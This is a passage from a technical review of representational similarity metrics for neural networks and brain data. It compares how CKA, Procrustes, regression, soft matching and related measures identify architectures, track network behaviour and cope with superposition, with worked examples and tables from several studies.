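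The effect can be extreme in language models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared the middle layers of two models of different designs, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5. CKA was between 0.81 and 0.82 when both were untrained, and between 0.013 and 0.015 when both were trained. The untrained models were also more similar by Procrustes, but nearest-neighbour overlap was three to six times higher for the trained models. A few dominant tokens could have pushed the trained CKA scores towards 0, as in the calculation for blocks above, and would have affected neighbour overlap much less. The high untrained scores could come from input structure or chance similarity. Shuffling the examples would help to distinguish the two, because it leaves only chance similarity.

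Sharing a nonlinear function, like sharing inputs, can make trained and untrained networks similar. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) uses SVCCA to compare recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. On a task that required adding up one of two noisy signals, trained and untrained networks with the ReLU function were on average more similar to each other than to networks with the hyperbolic tangent function. All the networks received the same inputs, so the extra similarity must have come from the choice of function.

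## Telling architectures apart

A metric that can match layers across two training runs of one network may still be unable to distinguish designs, because both runs share the same design. Neuroscientists need to know whether it can, because they use the same scores to argue that the brain works like one kind of network and not another. Han and colleagues began with the usual procedure, using linear regression to predict macaque recordings from fifteen convolutional and transformer networks. In V2, V4 and IT, the standard deviation of the scores across networks was below 0.03. One group, the VOneNets, stood out only in V1, the area whose known properties their design copies.

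The networks may be equally good models of the brain, or the metric may be unable to tell them apart. Brain recordings cannot show which is true, because the comparison is meant to reveal the brain's architecture. Han and colleagues therefore replaced the brain with artificial networks, whose architectures are known.

### Six candidates and a known answer

Each target network had one of six architectures, and all six were also candidates. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks, and CORnet-S adds recurrent connections. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and combines information across them by attention. MLP-Mixer-B/16 also uses patches, but applies fully connected operations instead of attention. The candidate with the same architecture as the target had a different initialisation, except for the Mixer, where the two had identical weights.

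Han and colleagues showed the networks 3,200 images of synthetic objects and sampled 3,000 units from each target layer. They scored every candidate with linear CKA and with the cross-validated ridge regression described earlier. These conditions were much easier than a real experiment because the responses contained no noise, the candidates included the correct one, and the sample of units was large. They estimated that a sample as sparse as real recordings would contain only 1 to 200 units per layer.

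For most target layers, regression gave the right architecture the highest median score, but for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a wrong architecture scored highest. An investigator could, for example, mistake ResNet18 for CORnet-S and infer recurrent connections that ResNet18 does not have. In some other layers, the right architecture's lead was not statistically significant.

CKA ranked the right architecture first for every target, but often by a small margin. Some wrong candidates scored nearly as high as the right one, even when the target was the Mixer and the right candidate had the same weights as the target.

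This contrast does not show whether regression's errors came from its flexibility, from a shortage of training images or from both. Regression had more features than training images, so its scores depended on the ridge penalty and on how variance was spread within each network.

### The choice of images and units

To measure how clearly a metric picks out the right candidate, Han and colleagues used an identifiability index,

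(s − m) / (s + m),

where s is the score of the matching architecture and m is the mean score of the others. They compared four image sets: the synthetic objects, 3,000 ImageNet photographs, 3,000 photographs from the web collection LAION, and 135 images of texture and noise. The index was higher for the three more realistic sets than for the textures with every target, and it rose with the depth of the layer. LAION images did as well as ImageNet images or better, although all the networks had trained on ImageNet.

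Textures did worst even in early layers, which is surprising because Brain-Score uses them for the early visual areas V1 and V2. However, the texture set is less than a twentieth the size of the others. Suppose that, with unlimited images, CKA would be 0.6 for the right architecture and 0.4 for the wrong ones, and that every layer has a participation ratio of 50. Chance similarity would then reduce the index from 0.20 to 0.19 with 3,000 images, but to 0.11 with 135. Regression would also do worse, since five-fold cross-validation leaves only 108 images for fitting. A fair comparison would test the textures against 135 photographs.

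When Han and colleagues recorded every unit in the target layers instead of 3,000, CKA clearly separated the right architecture from the rest. This result is trivial for the Mixer, because it was compared with a copy that had identical weights, which always gives a CKA of 1. For the other targets, the result suggests that sparse recording makes architectures harder to identify.

### Convolution against attention

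No candidate model of the brain will match it in every detail, so a useful metric should detect a general design principle even when the details differ. Han and colleagues tested this with 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers as candidates, and VGG13, ResNet34 and the transformer ViT-L/16 as targets. They never included the target's exact architecture among the candidates. For each target layer, they took each candidate's best score across its layers, which slightly favours deeper networks, and checked whether the two classes' scores differed significantly (p < 0.01).

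| Target network | Layers where CKA found no significant difference | Layers where regression found none |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 10 |

CKA, the less flexible metric, did worse than regression, but only on the transformer target. On the two convolutional networks, CKA failed at 8 layers and regression at 9. The overall difference between 15 and 10 is weak evidence that regression is better, because there were only three targets and their neighbouring layers are similar. It is stronger evidence that CKA does not identify architectures reliably. Even when the classes' scores differ significantly, the wrong class may have scored higher.

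Variety within each class probably explains much of the overlap. The transformers included three Swin networks, which restrict attention to local windows, making them more like convolutional networks. CKA responds to any difference in geometry, and two transformers with different widths and training recipes may differ in geometry as much as a transformer and a convolutional network do.

### Soft matching

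The metrics discussed so far all ignore rotations, so they cannot detect whether individual units respond alike in two networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) introduced a metric that can. Soft matching pairs up the units of two layers but lets a unit split its match among several partners, so the layers can have different widths.

Let xᵢ and yⱼ be features of X and Y, each centred and scaled to length 1, so that xᵢᵀyⱼ is their correlation. The soft matching score is the largest possible value of

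Σᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xᵢᵀyⱼ,

where P is a table of non-negative weights whose rows each sum to 1/p1 and whose columns each sum to 1/p2. One can think of P as a plan for shipping goods. Each unit of X supplies 1/p1 of the total, each unit of Y must receive 1/p2, and the plan sends as much as possible between units that correlate. When the layers have equal width, the best plan is a one-to-one matching and the score is the average correlation between partners.

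Soft matching limits the total weight each unit can give or receive, unlike the older approach of giving each unit its best partner. Suppose X and Y each have three units, every unit of X is uncorrelated with every unit of Y, and a third layer Z contains all six. Best-partner matching gives 1 for X with Z and for Y with Z, although X and Y share nothing. Soft matching gives 0.5 in both cases, because half of Z's units have no match in the other layer.

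In the four-example cloud used earlier, rotating the features by 45 degrees does not affect CKA but reduces the soft matching score to 0.63. Stretching one feature threefold lowers CKA but leaves the soft matching score at 1, because correlation does not depend on each unit's scale. Soft matching is therefore more sensitive than CKA to rotations and less sensitive to the scale of single units.

A metric like this is useful only if training tends to produce similar units in different networks. Khosla and Williams tested this by rotating one network's activations by increasing amounts and recomputing the score. The score fell steadily for networks with different initialisations, different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) and different training sets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The units therefore corresponded better than chance, though far from perfectly. Khosla and Williams suggest that the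 nonlinear function is responsible, since a network applies it to each unit separately and so treats the unit axes differently from other directions.

### Thirty-five vision models

Wu and colleagues compared soft matching with six other metrics on 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet. They sorted the models into six families by architecture and training method: supervised convolutional networks, supervised transformers, self-supervised convolutional networks, self-supervised transformers, ConvNeXt and Swin. The supervised models learned from labelled images, and the self-supervised models learned without labels. ConvNeXt and Swin mix features of convolutional networks and transformers.

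For each metric, they compared the final representation before the output in every pair of models, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They then calculated d-prime,

d′ = (μ_within − μ_between) / √((σ²_within + σ²_between) / 2),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores for pairs within a family and for pairs from different families.

| Metric | How it compares two representations | Mean d-prime |
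|---|---|---|
| RSA | Correlates tables of dissimilarities | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | Compares Gram matrices | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | Pairs units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Rotates one onto the other | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | Fits any linear map | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | Fits linear maps on both sides, weighted | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | Fits linear maps on both sides, truncated | 1.02 |

Metrics that fit a mapping separate architecture families less well as the mapping becomes more flexible. RSA and CKA, which fit no mapping, separate the families best. They could also distinguish supervised from self-supervised networks of the same architecture, particularly convolutional ones.

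Small differences in the table mean little, because four of the six families have only four members and so six pairs each. *Measuring the Measures* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Wu, Saha and colleagues, also reports how often a pair from the same family scores higher than a pair from different families. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The figure was 93 per cent for RSA, 90 per cent for both soft matching and Procrustes, and 81 per cent for regression.

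Han and colleagues' results for convolution and attention look very different from those of Wu and colleagues, and d-prime allows a rough comparison. With 12 and 14 networks of similar spread, a difference fails Han and colleagues' significance test if d-prime is below about 1.1. CKA failed that test at 15 layers, but its d-prime averaged 3.91 in Wu and colleagues' study. Wu and colleagues put hybrid designs in separate families, separated supervised from self-supervised models and compared only final layers. They tested whether a metric could distinguish narrow families, which is easier than detecting a principle shared by very different networks.

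### Whether overfitting explains regression's weak showing

Wu and colleagues used ordinary least squares without a penalty, so regression could have done badly because it had too few images for the width of the layers. In the standard versions of these models, the final representation has 4,096 features in AlexNet and VGG, 2,048 in the larger ResNets and 768 in ViT-B. With five-fold cross-validation, each regression trains on 40,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the factor by which overfitting multiplies the unexplained variance, calculated with the earlier formula for held-out scores. It also covers the other image collections on which Wu and colleagues repeated the test.

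| Features in the predictor | ImageNet (50,000 images) | Ecoset (28,250) | CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 2.05 |
| 2,048 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.34 |
| 768 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.11 |

On ImageNet, a true R² of 0.8 would appear as 0.78 even with the widest predictor, compared with 0.59 on CIFAR. Overfitting therefore cannot explain why regression separated the families so poorly on ImageNet. The pattern across metrics was similar for all four collections, although the risk of overfitting differed greatly between them.

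The case is less clear for PWCCA. Computing canonical correlations on all 50,000 images, with none held out, gives two unrelated layers an unweighted average of about 0.24 if each has 4,096 features and 0.10 if each has 768. PWCCA's weighting changes these values somewhat, but chance would still make wide layers look more alike than narrow ones, whatever their architecture family.

Unequal width may have hurt regression in another way. The supervised convolutional family includes ResNet18, with 512 features, and VGG networks, with 4,096. The ResNet's features can span at most 512 directions, so they may predict a VGG layer poorly even with unlimited images. Such pairs would lower the average score within the family and increase the spread of scores, and both effects reduce d-prime. Repeating the analysis with all layers reduced to the same number of dimensions would show how much this matters.

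### Combining several metrics

Since the metrics respond to different properties, Wu and colleagues also used Similarity Network Fusion, a method from genomics, to combine them. It turns each metric's scores into a graph in which similar models have strong links. It then repeatedly updates each graph, using the average of the other metrics' graphs and the links between each model and its five nearest neighbours. Links that appear in several graphs become stronger, and weak links that appear in only one tend to fade. The result is the average of the updated graphs.

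The fused scores had a d-prime of 12.42, about three times that of the best single metric. Averaging the metrics did not produce this gain. Wu and colleagues conclude that the metrics provide complementary information about model families.

However, part of the gain may come from the smoothing. Suppose scores within a family are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and scores between families are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which gives a d-prime of 3.7. If smoothing moves every score halfway towards the mean of its group, d-prime doubles to 7.3, although smoothing adds no new information and leaves the gap between the group means unchanged. Averaging over neighbours has a similar effect when most neighbours belong to the same family. Applying the same smoothing to one metric alone would show how much of the gain comes from combining several.

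In the fused graph, supervised convolutional networks and supervised transformers formed separate clusters, but most self-supervised models grouped together whatever their architecture. The exceptions were transformers trained to fill in missing parts of an image, which grouped with ConvNeXt and Swin. The training method can therefore affect a representation more than the architecture does, so a metric that scores two architectures as similar can be right.

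### Conflicting results from brain scans

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the metrics could distinguish brain regions. They compared ten visual regions across four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs, using functional MRI from the Natural Scenes Dataset. A good metric should score the same region in two people higher than different regions. RSA, CKA and soft matching again separated the regions better than more flexible mappings did, and fusion raised d-prime to 21.45, nearly five times that of the best single metric. They left out SVCCA and PWCCA because the large number of voxels relative to images had inflated those metrics' scores.

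*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 images from the same dataset and reached the opposite conclusion. Ridge regression was best at separating regions while matching the same region across people, and soft matching was worst. Ridge scores also followed the order of the visual areas, from V1 upwards, more closely than soft matching scores did. In Wu and colleagues' test, soft matching followed that order best among the metrics that fit a mapping.

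The type of regression could explain much of this disagreement. Wu and colleagues used ordinary least squares with only 800 training images. They excluded CCA because they had too few images, and the same shortage would make an unpenalised regression overfit. Thobani and colleagues used a ridge penalty, which limits overfitting. Overfitting therefore remains a plausible reason for regression's weak result on brain scans, though not on the vision models.

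The two studies also used different criteria. Thobani and colleagues used the silhouette score, (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average dissimilarity to members of the same group and b is the average dissimilarity to everything else. This score increases with similarity within a group, whereas d-prime increases with the size of the gap relative to the spread. The two measures can disagree, as a hypothetical case shows.

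| | Same region | Different regions | Spread of scores | d-prime | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict metric | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.11 |
| Flexible metric | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.43 |

The strict metric separates the regions more consistently, but it also scores the same region in two people as mostly different. Thobani and colleagues regard that as a failure, because a metric should allow for differences in detail between people's brains. This criterion cannot be the whole explanation, since soft matching beat regression on both measures for the 35 vision models.

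Acosta, Conwell and colleagues also judged metrics by how well they reflect cortical anatomy. They found that first-order metrics, which compare responses directly instead of comparing tables of similarities, were the most consistent across individuals. This result agrees better with Thobani and colleagues than with Wu and colleagues, who ranked RSA and CKA highly.

### How the metric changes the ranking of brain models

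The choice of metric can determine which network appears most like the brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* cites Soni and colleagues (2024) for the inconsistent rankings mentioned earlier. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) points out that if two sound metrics give very different results, they must be measuring different aspects of similarity.

Khosla and Williams compared two convolutional networks, a transformer and a hybrid of the two designs with brain responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset. The architectures scored about the same when they predicted the responses by regression, whereas soft matching gave convolutional networks higher scores than transformers in the ventral stream, the pathway associated with object recognition.

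Thobani and colleagues repeated this comparison with ridge regression in both directions. Predicting the brain from the networks barely separated the architectures, but predicting the networks from the brain separated them more strongly than soft matching did. They also tested topographic networks, whose training encourages neighbouring units on a simulated sheet to respond alike. One-way regression could not distinguish these from ordinary networks, but two-way regression favoured those with intermediate spatial organisation.

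The weak separation in many brain studies may therefore come partly from fitting only from network to brain. But fitting from brain to network has its own bias. The results of Kostousov and colleagues suggest that brain recordings can more easily predict a network whose variance lies in few dimensions, so a large difference between networks in this direction could reflect their dimensionality rather than their resemblance to the brain. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that recording only some neurons may affect these scores and leave the question to future work.

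Stricter mappings also did not separate models better overall in their mouse data, which came from 31 animals. Soft matching separated four candidate networks more strongly when predicting the brain from the networks, while regression separated them more strongly when predicting the networks from the brain. The methods were roughly equal when both directions were averaged.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* compared 47 image and video models with brain scans of ten people watching three-second clips, and found that several models tied for best in most brain regions. It counted a model as tied if its mean score fell within the best model's 95 per cent confidence interval. The highest-scoring models overall differed in architecture, training data and objective. With regression, the best models predicted a person's responses at least as well as other people's brains did in almost all regions.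 RSA scores did not reach that level.

Scoring as well as another person's brain is easier for a network than it seems, because the person's scan contains measurement noise and the network's activations do not. The study therefore also scores one model layer against every visual region and compares this profile with that of a real brain region. These profiles were very stable across people, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them, and models with equivalent scores for a single region had clearly different profiles. A metric that cannot separate models by a single score may therefore separate them by their scores across regions.

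### Two readings of weak separation

Wu and colleagues leave open why regression separates architectures so poorly. Regression may be insensitive to the differences between them, since RSA and CKA showed clear differences between the same models on the same images. Han and colleagues' finding that regression sometimes ranked a wrong architecture above the right one supports this explanation. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) also found that models such as ConvNeXts and ResNets form clusters by architecture. Their average intrinsic dimension did not differ systematically between architectures, so dimensionality alone does not explain the clusters.

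The other possibility is that regression is correct, and different architectures do contain much the same linearly readable information. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* supports this, as it found that networks with very different designs share a set of dimensions, and that reducing a network to fewer than ten of them has little effect on its similarity to the brain. Conwell et al. (2021), in *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*, found that the absence of convolution made very little difference to how well networks predicted brain data, whereas the training task had clear effects. Reweighting the features improved predictions, and the improvement carried over to thousands of new images, so it was not due to overfitting.

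According to *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Conwell and colleagues (2024) found that very different architectures can match the brain equally well, and that the variety of training images had the most consistent influence on the match. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* also cites earlier evidence that training data and objectives often matter more than architecture. On this view, a metric that strongly separates architectures may be picking up differences that have little to do with what the networks represent.

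Both readings can be true of the same networks. In the earlier example, two networks had the same directions but swapped variances, so they shared the same information and differed only in its arrangement. Regression's insensitivity to arrangement is a drawback only if the investigator wants to study the arrangement, as when asking which architecture produced the responses.

D-prime measures only the gap between within-family and between-family scores, so it cannot show how much information the architectures share. If they share nearly all of it, regression scores should be high both within and between families. But if even two networks of the same architecture predict each other poorly, equally low scores between families would not show that the families share much information.

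Existing evidence suggests that similarity scores between networks with the same architecture are often modest. Han and colleagues found that AlexNet predicted brain recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. Thobani and colleagues found a likely reason in a set of AlexNets that differed only in their initialisation and the order of their training images. A linear map related the activations of any two networks closely before a layer applied its nonlinear function, but only moderately well afterwards in the middle layers. The activations were closely related again at the input to the next nonlinear function.

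They therefore designed a mapping that undoes the nonlinear function, fits a linear map and applies the function again. It predicted the other network more accurately than ridge regression and also separated different layers better. A seven-layer neural network used as the mapping predicted about as accurately but separated the layers less clearly, and soft matching did worst on both measures. Making a mapping stricter therefore does not by itself make it better at telling layers apart. Ordinary regression cannot follow the nonlinear function, so it underestimates the similarity of networks that share an architecture. This could narrow the measured gap between families even when their architectures differ.

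The shared-information reading is thus well supported for the part of a representation that a linear map can recover, and largely untested for the rest. Inflexible metrics can also miss differences between networks. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with an added objective that changed how the units were grouped. RSA, CKA and Procrustes scores did not change significantly, although the two sets of networks differed in their weight patterns and in which parts of the input influenced their answers.

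## Whether the scores track what networks do

Layers, initialisations and architectures make convenient tests because we know the right answers in advance. But they describe how a network is built, and researchers often want to know what it does. Two networks that differ only in initialisation may give different answers to unusual inputs, and networks with different architectures may make the same mistakes. If a score is to support conclusions about behaviour, it should change when, and only when, behaviour changes.

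*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) calls two representations functionally similar if they support the same downstream behaviours, even if they encode information differently. One test is model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, sometimes through a connecting layer, and measures how well the combined network performs.

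No metric computed from a single layer can track behaviour perfectly. A representation can undergo an invertible linear change while the output stays the same, because the next layer can undo the change. Changing only the next layer's weights alters the output but not the representation, so every metric still gives a perfect score. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) analyses linear networks with one hidden layer and finds that representational and functional similarity can each occur without the other. It also finds that networks robust to noise in their weights have much less freedom and must use representations specific to the task. Similarity scores may therefore reveal more about function in such networks.

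### Sensitivity to changes that matter

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, borrowed the terms "sensitive" and "specific" from statistics. A metric is sensitive if it responds to changes that affect a network's behaviour, and specific if it does not respond to changes that leave behaviour the same. They began with two informal tests on BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 units.

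The specificity test used five pairs of BERT models that differed only in initialisation. Under PWCCA, the seventh layers of two such models were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own model. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than to layers 4 and 10 of their own models. Under Procrustes, they were closer to each other only when compared with layers four or five steps away in the same model.

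To test sensitivity, they removed principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a probe, a linear classifier, to label film reviews as positive or negative from what remained. The probe scored 80 per cent on the intact layer, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They counted a removal as detectable once the distance from the intact layer exceeded the metric's usual distance between two initialisations.

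| Metric | Share of components removed before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Ding and colleagues say CKA misses changes in all but the ten largest components, although 3 per cent of 768 is about 23. The overlap formula shows why CKA changes little until most components are gone. If we remove the smallest components, the CKA score against the intact layer is the square root of the remaining components' share of the summed squared variances. The normalised Procrustes similarity is the square root of their share of the summed variances. If the variance of the i-th component is proportional to 1/i, keeping 23 of 768 components gives a CKA of 0.99 and a Procrustes similarity of 0.72.

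Both tests rest on intuition, since they assume that initialisation never affects behaviour. Ding and colleagues therefore devised a procedure that measures behaviour directly.

1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as layer or initialisation.
2. Take the one with the highest accuracy as the reference.
3. For every representation, compute its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
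4. Report the rank correlation between the two.

The most accurate network serves as the reference because two inaccurate networks can make different mistakes, so their representations can be far apart even when their accuracy is equal. The table gives Spearman correlations, averaged over layers where the test used several.

| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
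| Layer and initialisation (BERT) | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Layer and initialisation (BERT) | Probe: film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Components removed and initialisation (BERT) | Probe: film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed (BERT) | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds (BERT) | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
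| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds (BERT) | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Layer and initialisation (ResNet-14) | Probe: CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Layer and initialisation (ResNet-14) | Probe: house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| Initialisation (ResNet-14) | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

PWCCA has no scores for the image networks because they had more features than examples. Procrustes came first in only one of the six language tests but never came last, so the case for it is its consistency. Its average over those tests was 0.58, only slightly above CKA's 0.56 and PWCCA's 0.54.

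The test with misleading sentences, which changes how one should read the first informal test, used 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model. Each copy was fine-tuned (trained further) with a different seed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies performed about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent on pairs that share many words but do not follow from each other. The distances that Ding and colleagues computed from ordinary sentences alone partly predicted accuracy on these misleading pairs.

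Some of the variation between seeds that PWCCA detects therefore reflects differences in behaviour, which a metric that ignored all of that variation would miss. CKA came close to doing this in the last layer, where its correlation was 0.19, against 0.57 for PWCCA, but it did slightly better than the other two metrics in layers 6 and 7. The same caution applies to the layer-matching tests of Kornblith and colleagues, because they treat any difference between initialisations as irrelevant.

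All three metrics largely failed when both the pretraining and the fine-tuning seeds varied. The two metrics tested on corrupted images also largely failed. The Procrustes correlation was −0.23 for images with altered contrast, so networks closer to the reference tended to differ more from it in accuracy. Ding and colleagues suggest that these networks varied too little in accuracy for the metrics to detect a pattern, or that two sources of variation are harder to account for than one.

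### Twenty-four metrics on six tests

The *ReSi* benchmark extends this approach to 24 metrics, 14 architectures and seven datasets. The architectures are seven image networks, three language models and four networks for graphs, such as sets of papers linked by citations. All but one of the tests use the last hidden layer.

Two tests compare similarity scores directly with behaviour. For each architecture and dataset, the developers trained ten networks with different seeds, which gives 45 pairs. The first test correlates each metric's scores with the pairs' differences in accuracy, and the second correlates them with the differences in their individual predictions. The second is more informative because two networks can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes.

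Three other tests use groups of five networks, with each group trained under a different condition. A good metric should score pairs within a group higher than pairs from different groups. In one test, the groups learned from labels that were random to different degrees. In another, the training data contained a shortcut, such as a coloured dot, that indicated an image's class more reliably for some groups than for others. In the third, the groups trained on data with different amounts of augmentation, such as added noise. The developers checked that the groups behaved differently and dropped those whose accuracies overlapped. The sixth test checks whether similarity falls as layers of the same network get further apart.

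No metric ranked first in all three domains. Averaged over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes was always in the top half. Jaccard similarity, a form of nearest-neighbour overlap, ranked first for vision. The CCA variants generally did worse than metrics based on alignment, Gram matrices or neighbours. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which uses the benchmark to evaluate metrics that compare several layers at once, also describes performance as very task-dependent.

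Results for one language model and one image network show how much the order can change. In each cell, the first number is for BERT on film reviews and the second is for ResNet18 on 100 ImageNet classes. The group tests use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pair within a group scores higher than every pair from different groups. The other tests use Spearman correlations, with signs set so that higher is better.

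| Test | CKA | Procrustes | Regression | PWCCA | SVCCA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | −0.38 / 0.19 | −0.33 / −0.02 | −0.08 / 0.29 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Prediction difference | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.02 / 0.21 | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.47 / 0.21 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.40 / 0.91 | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
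| Shortcuts | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.46 / 0.99 | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.36 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.40 / 0.94 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.40 | 0.39 / 0.79 |
| Layer order | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.90 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.64 / 0.20 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

Regression and PWCCA did much worse on the language model than on the image network in the three group tests, and overfitting may be part of the reason. *ReSi* computes both without holding out any examples. The film-review validation set has 872 sentences and BERT has 768 features, so the null baseline for R² is 768/871, or 0.88. For ResNet18, with 512 features and 5,000 images, it is only 0.10. All BERT pairs have the same baseline, so overfitting does not favour any pair. But the high baseline confines the scores to the range from 0.88 to 1, where sampling noise can easily change their order.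 These results are therefore weak evidence against regression with held-out examples.

Small choices in preparing the data also affected the results. *ReSi* includes two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they first scale both representations to the same overall size. For BERT, the unscaled version separated the random-label groups much better than the scaled one (0.86 against 0.49). For a graph network, the unscaled version tracked differences in predictions far worse (−0.18 against 0.63). The overall size of the activations was therefore useful in the first test and misleading in the second.

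### Agreement with the networks' decisions

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared the behaviour of 19 vision models in more detail. They trained a linear classifier on each model's activations for 20 image datasets, which included stylised photographs, silhouettes, faces and flowers. For every pair of models, they measured how similar the two classifiers' outputs were and whether the classifiers confused the same classes and failed on the same images. They correlated these behavioural similarities with the scores from each metric.

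| Metric | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Regression separated trained from untrained networks with a d-prime of only 0.55, against 3.73 for Procrustes. Bo and colleagues attribute regression's low score to its flexibility, noting that a trained network can predict an untrained one's activations well. Overfitting in the narrow sense does not explain the score, because they used ridge regression and evaluated it on held-out images.

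The behavioural measures also agreed with one another more than the representational metrics did, with an average correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.58. All the behavioural measures separated trained from untrained networks, with a d-prime of at least 1.68, but none separated convolutional networks from transformers with a d-prime above 0.61. Among the representational metrics, soft matching separated these architectures best, with a d-prime of 1.61. How well a metric separates architectures, the criterion Wu and colleagues used, is therefore a poor guide to whether it tracks behaviour.

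The design may have favoured CKA and Procrustes because the models included untrained versions of four architectures, which behave very differently from trained networks. A metric that detected only this difference would still correlate with behaviour. Recomputing the correlations for trained networks alone would show how much agreement remains. The near-zero results that Ding and colleagues obtained for some sets of seeds suggest that the agreement could be much weaker. Bo and colleagues leave finer distinctions between networks to future work.

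The other feature is that the study used a linear classifier to define behaviour. CKA measures the average agreement between linear readouts with small weights, so some agreement with trained linear classifiers is expected. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that a different readout, such as one that uses only a few units, could change the ranking. Their results support using CKA and Procrustes to study what a linear classifier would do with a layer, which covers many but not all practical uses.

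### The same content packed differently

Two networks can represent the same things and still get a low score. Some interpretability researchers think that networks use superposition, encoding more properties of their inputs than they have units by giving the properties overlapping directions in activation space. This can work if only a few properties are present in any one input, because a suitable nonlinear decoder can then recover them.

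Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out what superposition does to similarity scores. Suppose two networks encode the same L properties in p units each, with p smaller than L. Let Z be the table of property values, with one row per example, so that X = ZA and Y = ZB, where A and B have L rows and p columns. If the properties are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then with many examples

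CKA ≈ tr(AAᵀBBᵀ) / (‖AAᵀ‖ ‖BBᵀ‖).

The score no longer depends on Z, only on how each network packs the properties. If both packings are random and independent, the average score is about p/(p + L). RSA has the same limit. Regression is affected too, because each network keeps a different p-dimensional projection of the L properties, so its R² is about p/L.

Suppose each input has 10 of 1,000 possible properties, and two networks have 100 units each. Exact recovery requires on the order of 10 × ln(1,000/10), or about 46, units, so both networks could retain all the information. Their CKA would still be only 100/1,100, or about 0.09.

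CKA can also rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that two networks that shared only some properties could have a higher CKA than two that shared all of them but compressed them more heavily. For example, if two networks have 500 units each and share half of their 1,000 properties, the same reasoning gives 0.5 × 500/1,500, or 0.17, nearly twice the score of the pair above that shares everything. Besides chance similarity, larger networks may look more alike because they have more units and may need to compress less.

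Liu and colleagues propose using sparse autoencoders to recover the properties, then comparing those directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, only a few of which are non-zero for any example. In simulations where the autoencoders learned from the true properties, this brought regression scores back to nearly 1. Autoencoders that learned from activations alone reversed most of the drop in scores.

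The evidence from real networks is weaker. Liu and colleagues used two image models, DINO and CLIP, and found that one model's sparse code usually predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. However, they trained the autoencoders that produced these codes jointly, with an objective that trained each model's code to reconstruct the other model's activations. The code is also a nonlinear function of the activations, so it could outperform a linear prediction from the raw activations even without superposition. The result is consistent with superposition but does not show that superposition lowered the raw scores.

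The theory also assumes that the two packings are unrelated. Liu and colleagues note a partial counterexample in vision, where similar types of neuron appear across individuals and species. The low scores are accurate as measures of linear readout, since a weighted sum of one network's units generally cannot reproduce the other's, and they mislead only if they are read as measures of shared content.

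### Matching scores with different internal organisation

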